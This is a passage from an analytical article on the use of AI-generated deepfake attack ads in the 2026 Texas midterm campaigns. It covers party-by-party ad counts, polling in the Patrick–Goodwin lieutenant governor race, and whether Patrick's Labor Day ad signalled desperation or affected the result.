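Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, also objected to the genuine part. He told Dale that a post "lands differently" when viewers see the candidate read it, and that people could reasonably call the result deceptive. The performance also makes an old post look like something Talarico was saying in 2026.

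"King James" mixes real and invented material much more thoroughly. In it, a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue on God and gender. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) reports that the script joins fragments of his real remarks, some reworded, into a speech he never gave. He did once call himself "a Christian who hates Christianity", but the ad leaves out his explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus's teachings so radical. Paxton's campaign did not answer when The Advocate asked why it hadn't used authentic video.

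Some ads use invented quotations. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff never said this, and the clip has no absurd element, such as a talking raccoon, to alert viewers that it is fake.

Patrick's ad is one of those that use invented words, so he could not have used the NRSC's defense. The NRSC wanted viewers to take the words in its ad seriously as Talarico's. Blakemore instead called Patrick's material parody, a defense that depends on viewers recognizing the words as made up.

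In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Greenwood (2026) reports this result in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* but doesn't mention any exception for jokes, so some of these voters might have forgiven a football parody.

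### Counting the ads by party

The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising. The group published its first figures in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) on May 28. It updated them in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) on September 4, the day before Patrick posted the Labor Day ad. Greenwood and Rogelberg both report the October count.

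| Published | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The remaining ads came from independents and groups without a clear party leaning. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final total and said that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads. That figure may be their share of the spending rather than of the ads, because in October Republicans had 88 percent of the spending but only 81 percent of the ads, and a nine-point jump in their share of ads in the last few weeks would be surprising.

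To build the list, the researchers followed news reports of AI ads, searched for AI disclaimers and had staff watch for AI visuals. They took the spending estimates from AdImpact, a company that tracks political ads. The staff had only just started watching for AI visuals in May, so some of the later growth comes from better searching. The share of ads with disclaimers may have fallen for the same reason, since a list built largely by searching for disclaimers will contain many ads that have them. Political advertising of every kind also increases as an election approaches.

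Even so, the use of AI ads did rise. Twenty of the 33 ads in the first count had premiered since the beginning of April. The project had found less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle, and better searching can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Tuquero also cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and public would react.

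Republicans ran AI ads alongside conventional ones, but AI ads remained a small part of the campaign. The $19.7 million found by May equaled about 1 percent of what advertisers had spent on races for Congress and governor. In the two weeks ending October 11, the two sides spent $463 million on Senate races alone, more than three times what the project had found for AI ads in the entire cycle.

The October percentages work out to about 178 Republican ads and 26 Democratic ones, or almost seven to one. Bigger Republican budgets explain little of this difference, since Republicans accounted for about 58 percent of the Senate spending in those two weeks but 88 percent of the spending on AI ads.

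Search bias could explain some of the gap between the parties. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said that it catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. If Democrats mostly used AI for background shots, the project would have undercounted their ads. But even if it missed no Republican ads, it would have had to miss about 150 Democratic ones for the parties to be equal.

The count also differs from the Current's claim because it includes any ad that AI helped to make, even one with only a generated handshake, and not just attack ads or deepfakes. The Examiner wrote in June that campaigns used AI almost entirely for attacks, so this difference may not matter much. A larger difference is that the project counts advertising with an estimated cost. It may therefore leave out the football video if, as seems likely, Patrick posted it without paying to promote it.

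Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the parties in March from a review of publicly available ads, but it gave no totals. An incident database, such as the one Purdue University researchers maintain, can include unpaid posts. However, many political deepfakes come from anonymous users with no tie to a campaign, and no breakdown of the 2026 cases by party seems to be public.

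### Democratic uses and the parties' rules

Reuters named California Governor Gavin Newsom the most notable Democratic user of AI video. Newsom has frequently posted deepfakes that mock Trump, including one of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. Dale notes that much of this material is plainly satirical. The Labor Day ad is too. Newsom's videos would probably also be missing from the Wesleyan count, because they are social media posts.

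In Texas, Crockett posted the video of herself and Trump as babies on December 11, 2025, before any of the ads in the Texas list. On February 8 she released an ad that ends with her standing in a huge crowd. The Texas Tribune reported that Google's AI tool Gemini indicated the image was made with Google software. Crockett's campaign praised the work of the people who made the ad but didn't say whether they had used AI.

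The crowd image was not an attack on anyone, but it could have misled more people than Patrick's football jokes, because large crowds are common at rallies and viewers treat them as evidence of support.

Other Democratic uses were milder. Harry Dunn, running for Congress in Maryland, briefly showed AI-generated men in suits labeled "Crypto" and "AIPAC" (a pro-Israel lobbying group) throwing golden basketballs at a carnival. The most harmful example came in 2024, when a consultant working for the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips hired someone to imitate Joe Biden's voice for a robocall that urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. None of the Texas ads told people not to vote.

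Neither national party seems to have published a rule on deepfakes in ads. Axios reported that by April the NRSC had made more than half a dozen AI ads against Democrats, including one styled as a video game. Reuters found in March that the Democrats' national campaign committees had not tried to match the NRSC.

The Democratic National Committee's AI policy covers which software its staff may use, not AI ads. It bars them from using ChatGPT and Claude but lets them use Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official told Axios that the committee chose Gemini because it worked well with its existing tools.

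Individual Democrats went further, though their promises did not bind anyone else in the party. Ossoff's campaign said it would not use deepfakes that show an opponent saying things they did not say. Goodwin told the Current that she had no need for negative AI ads because there was already plenty of information about Patrick.

### The sponsors' reasons and the objections

Republican admakers most readily cited low cost and speed as their reasons for using AI. Brady Smith, a Republican strategist, told Reuters that the technology was cheap enough for local groups. In February, a county Republican committee in Virginia released three AI ads against the state's new governor, Abigail Spanberger. One spliced invented lines about "commie socialist Marxism" into footage of a real speech she gave.

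Sponsors also wanted attention. According to Dale, the NRSC saw little downside in deepfakes because outrage and news coverage spread the message further. Patrick's ad gained publicity in the same way. Collins's campaign said it wanted to get around established media coverage that it considered lopsided. FiftyPlusOne speculates that such videos do more to excite existing supporters and raise money than to persuade anyone.

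These reasons don't explain why Republicans used AI so much more than Democrats, who could have had the same savings and publicity. Travis Ridout, another director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to tolerate AI ads because leaders such as Trump have supported the technology. A May poll by Siena University and The New York Times, cited by FiftyPlusOne, partly supports this. Republicans were less negative about AI than Democrats, but more of them called it mostly bad (27 percent) than mostly good (22 percent). Among Democrats, 42 percent called it mostly bad and 14 percent mostly good.

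Access to the tools can't be the main explanation either. In a survey by the consultants' association, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones used AI every day, Axios reported. That gap is far smaller than seven to one. Many Democratic consultants evidently had the tools but didn't use them in their ads, or at least not in ways viewers could recognize.

Talarico's campaign objected to the ads throughout the year. After "King James" came out, Talarico said he had tried to pass a law banning deepfakes because they mislead people, and accused the ad's makers of lying about a candidate. Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of Public Citizen, told Tuquero that before AI, faking scenes like these would have taken a whole movie studio, and that few candidates would have gone to the trouble for something viewers could still easily spot.

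Amy Kristin Sanders, who teaches media law at Penn State, told Shamy that the Texas ads went further than those in other states and made people less sure of what they could trust. Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned FOX 26 Houston that the remedy might do more harm than the ads if officials began to treat the use of AI as a reason to censor a campaign's message.

### Whether it was a shared strategy

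Republicans had a common model in the Trump White House, which had been posting AI videos and memes since 2025. Collins defended his Ossoff ad by saying that his team was "doing it just like the White House". Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Tuquero that the administration's use of AI imagery was "a really normalizing force". In October 2025, almost a year before the Labor Day ad, *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier, 2025) said that Republicans looked ready to exploit AI in the midterms while Democrats were mostly reacting.

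The attacks on Talarico also repeated one another. A fake Talarico calls Jesus a "radical feminist" in a Citizens for Sanity ad from June and again in Paxton's ad from September. The NRSC video, "King James" and the last scene of Patrick's ad all mock his views on gender. The ads' makers could have chosen this material independently, though, because the same few remarks by Talarico had been circulating among Republicans for years.

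There is no public evidence that Patrick's campaign coordinated its ad with Paxton's campaign, the NRSC or Citizens for Sanity. Some of the Republicans who made these ads were political rivals. Cornyn and Paxton each targeted the other with an AI video within about two months.

The Republican turn to AI attack ads looks more like campaigns copying one another than following a plan. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Dale that once one campaign demonstrates a tactic, others adopt it to avoid falling behind. She expected AI video to become routine in both parties. If so, the Republican lead of 2026 may not last. After the election, Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026).

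## Polls, the election result and the claim of desperation

Goodwin told the San Antonio Current that the fake images and invented statements showed that Patrick's campaign was desperate. Most candidates would say something similar about an opponent's attack ad. The Current attributed both Patrick's and Paxton's AI ads to "increasingly tight polling" but cited no poll.

Most polls before Labor Day showed Patrick's lead holding steady, and he had been running AI ads since June. Both facts weaken the argument that his campaign turned to AI attacks because it knew the lieutenant governor's race was tightening by Labor Day, though the campaign probably did expect a hard race.

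### The polls before and after Labor Day

The Texas Politics Project, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, polled the race three times. It surveyed registered voters for *June Poll Finds a Competitive U.S. Senate race in Texas* and its August report, *New UT/Texas Politics Project Poll Finds Talarico Leading Paxton, Abbott Leading Hinojosa* (2026). It surveyed likely voters for its October report, *Latest UT/Texas Politics Poll Finds Historic Levels of Competition* (2026).

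Texas Southern University's survey center polled likely voters in July for *Texas 2026* (Adams and Jones, 2026) and again for its October edition. FOX 26 Houston's *Patrick trails Democrat in Texas lieutenant governor’s race, new poll says* (2026) covers the Texas Pulse Poll, which ReconMR conducts for Texas A&M's Bush School. FOX 4's *New polling shows Texas Republicans leading in several key statewide races* (2026) includes August results from Texas Public Opinion Research, which calls itself nonpartisan, though a former Democratic candidate runs it.

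| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Margin of error (points) | Patrick | Goodwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Politics Project | June 5-12 | 1,200 registered voters | ±2.83 | 43% | 36% |
| Texas Pulse Poll | June | — | — | 49% | 44% |
| Texas Southern University | July 27-30 | 1,200 likely voters | ±2.83 | 46% | 39% |
| Texas Pulse Poll | July 27-30 | 619 likely voters | ±4.7 | 46% | 48% |
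| Texas Politics Project | August 5-13 | 1,200 registered voters | ±2.83 (±3.58 after weighting) | 42% | 35% |
| Texas Public Opinion Research | August 21-24 | 1,000 likely voters | ±3.3 | 47% | 41% |
| *Patrick posts the Labor Day ad* | *September 5* | | | | |
| Texas Politics Project | September 25-October 5 | 861 likely voters | ±3.34 | 46% | 49% |
| Texas Southern University | October 21-25 | 2,000 likely voters | ±2.19 | 49% | 45% |

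Texas Public Opinion Research polled the race again in mid-October, so the list is not complete.

Pollsters choose and weight their samples differently, so the best way to test for a trend is to compare each pollster's results with its own earlier ones. Patrick led by 7 points in both the June and August polls from the Texas Politics Project. Only the Texas Pulse Poll showed a large change over the summer, from a 5-point lead for Patrick to a 2-point lead for Goodwin.

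That 7-point swing is weaker evidence than it looks. A poll's margin of error applies to each candidate's share. The error on the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as large, or about 9 points in the July Texas Pulse Poll. The error on the change in that gap from one poll to the next is larger still, about 13 points if the June sample was of similar size. Texas Southern polled nearly twice as many people on the same four days in July and found Patrick ahead by 7.

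Patrick led by an average of 4.5 points in the four polls from late July and August. A UT Tyler poll before the March primaries had him leading by 5 among registered voters. So the race was much closer than in 2022, when Patrick won by 10 points, but it had been that close since the winter. The main evidence that the race was "increasingly tight" on Labor Day is one small poll.

Patrick's lead was less secure than it looked, though. In July, Adams and Jones found that 14 percent of Talarico's supporters had not decided on a candidate for lieutenant governor, compared with 5 percent of Paxton's. If all those undecided voters had chosen the same party in both races, Patrick's lead would have shrunk from 7 points to about 3. A campaign consultant would have seen from that poll that Goodwin could gain a lot of ground just by becoming better known among Democrats.

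Better evidence that the race was tightening came after the ad. Serrano (2026), in *Vikki Goodwin ousts longtime Texas Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick*, writes that the race became unexpectedly close in the final weeks. Patrick's lead in the Texas Southern polls fell from 7 points in July to 4 in October. The Texas Politics Project's October poll put Goodwin ahead by 3, a 10-point change since August, but some of that change may have come from the poll's switch to likely voters. Cobler (2026), in *Democrats in several statewide Texas races narrowly lead Republicans*, reports that 53 percent of Democrats in that poll were extremely enthusiastic about voting, compared with 37 percent of Republicans, so the switch probably helped Goodwin.

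Goodwin led in the Texas Pulse Poll released on August 7, four weeks before the Labor Day ad. Some later coverage treated her October lead as her first, but it was only her first in the Texas Politics Project's polls. Patrick's campaign could have been reacting to the August poll but not to the later one, which began on September 25.

### The Senate and governor's races

The Current may have had other races in mind. It wrote about Patrick and Paxton together, and the Senate race got far more attention. Three of the polls from before Labor Day covered all three offices:

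| Poll | Senate | Governor | Lieutenant governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Southern University, July | Talarico by 2 | Abbott by 6 | Patrick by 7 |
| Texas Politics Project, August | Talarico by 3 | Abbott by 5 | Patrick by 7 |
| Texas Public Opinion Research, August | Talarico by 6 | Abbott by 7 | Patrick by 6 |

Paxton trailed in all three polls and Patrick led in all three, so a single sentence about both obscures that difference. The Current's wording also doesn't fit the trend in the Senate race. Texas Public Opinion Research's *October Poll* (2026) shows Talarico's lead in monthly polls narrowing from 6 points in August to 5 in September and 4 in October, which means the race was tightening in Paxton's favor.

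The governor's race had the most headlines about tightening, such as FOX 7 Austin's *Texas governor’s race tightens as Abbott’s lead over Hinojosa shrinks* (2026). FOX 4's *New poll gives Talarico slight lead over Paxton, shows governor’s race tied* (2026) reported a late July Fox News poll that had Abbott ahead 50 to 49, and The Center Square covered another that had him ahead 46.9 to 45.8. Those numbers would have worried any Republican on the same ballot, including Patrick, but they measured support for Abbott, whose campaign did not make the Labor Day ad.

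### What Patrick knew, and why he might have used AI

Patrick was pessimistic about 2026 long before Labor Day. At a conference in April, he said Republicans would have a "tough time" keeping the Texas House, and San Angelo LIVE! reports that he spent months giving supporters and fellow Republicans similar warnings. The warnings were about the party, not specifically his own seat, and politicians often predict disaster to motivate donors and volunteers. Even so, he can hardly have expected a normal year. His campaign would almost certainly have seen the August headlines reporting that he trailed. If the campaign did its own polling, none of it is public.

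Patrick's behavior toward Goodwin is stronger evidence. He had largely ignored his opponents in his three previous races for the office, but by late summer he was naming Goodwin and running ads against her. An incumbent who is comfortably ahead usually avoids mentioning an unknown challenger, because an attack gives the challenger free publicity. In July only 27 percent of likely voters knew enough about Goodwin to have an opinion of her. Patrick's decision to name her anyway suggests he no longer thought it was safe to ignore her.

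This explains why he attacked Goodwin, but not why he used AI to do it. His August ad about her appears to have used real footage, so he had already attacked her in a conventional way. He began running AI ads in June, when he led Goodwin by 5 to 7 points and was mainly attacking Talarico. If worry about his own race had led him to use AI, he would more likely have started later in the summer and targeted Goodwin first.

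Other explanations fit the ad at least as well. The college football season was starting that weekend, which accounts for the date and the theme. Patrick is a former sportscaster and could have thought of a stadium stunt without bad polls. The low price of AI video probably mattered less, because his campaign could easily have paid for actors. Speed may have been a bigger factor, since a joke about opening weekend is stale a week later. Republicans had also been using AI against one another for months by then.

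None of these explanations rules out worry about the election, and Patrick may well have had several reasons. But "desperation" implies that the campaign thought ordinary methods had failed, and there is no public evidence of that. Patrick was ahead in three of the four most recent polls. He also doesn't appear to have paid to promote the ad, as a rich campaign probably would have if it thought the video might save it. Messages among his staff or an internal poll from August could change this assessment.

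### The results on November 3

All three Democrats in the ad won. Goodwin beat Patrick, who conceded after midnight, Talarico beat Paxton for the Senate seat, and Hinojosa beat Abbott. Trump had carried Texas by 14 points two years earlier.

San Angelo LIVE! says Goodwin beat Patrick "handily", which is vague, but even a one-vote win would mean that the last Texas Southern poll overstated Patrick's margin by 4 points. That poll had Abbott ahead by 3 points, as did Texas Public Opinion Research's October poll when it pressed undecided voters to choose. The Texas Politics Project had all three Democrats narrowly ahead, and *Texas General Election 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,625 likely voters, had Hinojosa ahead by 1 point and Talarico by 6.

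In his concession statement, Patrick described "a wave election in Texas and across the country" and mentioned affordability, gas prices, data centers and 765-kilovolt power lines as possible reasons for the result. He said that the election was fair and that he accepted it. The wave explanation is convenient for a losing candidate because it doesn't blame him personally.

Polling supports much of the claim. In August 2026 the Texas Politics Project found that 67 percent of Texas voters were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods, and 57 percent opposed having a data center built in their community. Republicans were split almost evenly on data centers, with 45 percent in favor and 43 percent against. The share of Texas Republicans who were extremely enthusiastic about voting fell from 52 percent in August 2022 to 39 percent in August 2026.

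Patrick's list left out his push for a THC ban. In the August poll, 22 percent of voters approved of how state leaders were handling marijuana and THC laws, while 46 percent disapproved. Patrick was also less popular than Abbott. Voters viewed Patrick 31 percent favorably and 39 percent unfavorably, while Abbott's ratings were even at 45 percent each. In October, though, Patrick was 1 point behind Abbott in the Texas Southern poll and 2 points behind in the Texas Politics Project's. The gap should have been much larger if voters had a serious problem with Patrick personally.

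Before the vote, most analysts also emphasized party over the candidates. Jim Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project, told Cobler that the close races below the top of the ticket reflected "blunt force party allegiance" and the mobilization of each party's voters. Kirby Goidel, a political scientist at Texas A&M, made a similar point to FOX 26 Houston in August, noting that 56 percent of likely voters had no opinion of Goodwin in the poll she led, so many of them must have been relying on party labels and the general political mood. *Vikki Goodwin gives Dan Patrick a race for lieutenant governor* (Serrano, 2026) describes Goodwin as riding a "political tailwind" that Democrats felt at every level of the ballot.

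San Angelo LIVE! gives Goodwin herself somewhat more credit, reporting that she seemed to be getting through to voters by late summer. The share of likely voters with an opinion of her rose from 27 to 53 percent between the two Texas Southern polls. Her campaigning, Patrick's attacks and the news about her complaint could all have contributed, but the polls don't measure their separate effects.

### Why the defeat doesn't show what the ad did

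The election result doesn't show whether the ad helped or hurt Patrick. Everyone the ad mocked won, but he might have lost by more without it. Abbott lost on the same day, and anything strong enough to defeat both men could easily have hidden a small effect from one video, in either direction.

The Texas Southern polls allow a rough check, because Adams and Jones asked about seven statewide races in both July and October. Goodwin and Hinojosa each cut her Republican opponent's lead by 3 points, while Talarico's lead stayed at 2 points. In the four races whose candidates weren't in the ad, the change ranged from a 1-point gain for the Republican to a 2-point gain for the Democrat. Goodwin's and Hinojosa's slightly larger gains are weak evidence of a backlash, because polls of this size can't reliably detect differences of a point or two, and both women had become much better known between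 the two polls.

The ad's effect was probably too small for any ordinary poll to measure. Suppose, very generously, that 900,000 different Texas voters watched it and 2% of them switched from Goodwin to Patrick. Those 18,000 switches would change the gap between the candidates by 36,000 votes, which is less than half a percentage point in an electorate of about 8 million, roughly the 2022 turnout.

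A randomized experiment could have measured the ad's effect on people who watched it. Researchers would have shown it to some Texas voters in September, shown others an unrelated video, and then asked both groups about Goodwin and their vote. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference in support would have required nearly 10,000 people in each group. A smaller study could have tested whether viewers believed afterward that Goodwin wanted to tax soda. Earlier experiments suggest that even a fake that viewers recognize can lower their opinion of its target.

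Comparing people who happened to see the ad with people who didn't would be much less useful, because Patrick's followers on X were more likely to see it and most of them presumably supported him already. Interviewing the same voters before and after September 5 would reduce that problem, especially if the researchers knew who had watched the video and who had only heard about it on the news.

Patrick's campaign may have some of this information, because campaigns often test ads on small panels before releasing them, and X gives account holders figures on how people respond to their posts. Someone with a saved copy of the ad could still run the experiment, but the participants would now know that Goodwin won.
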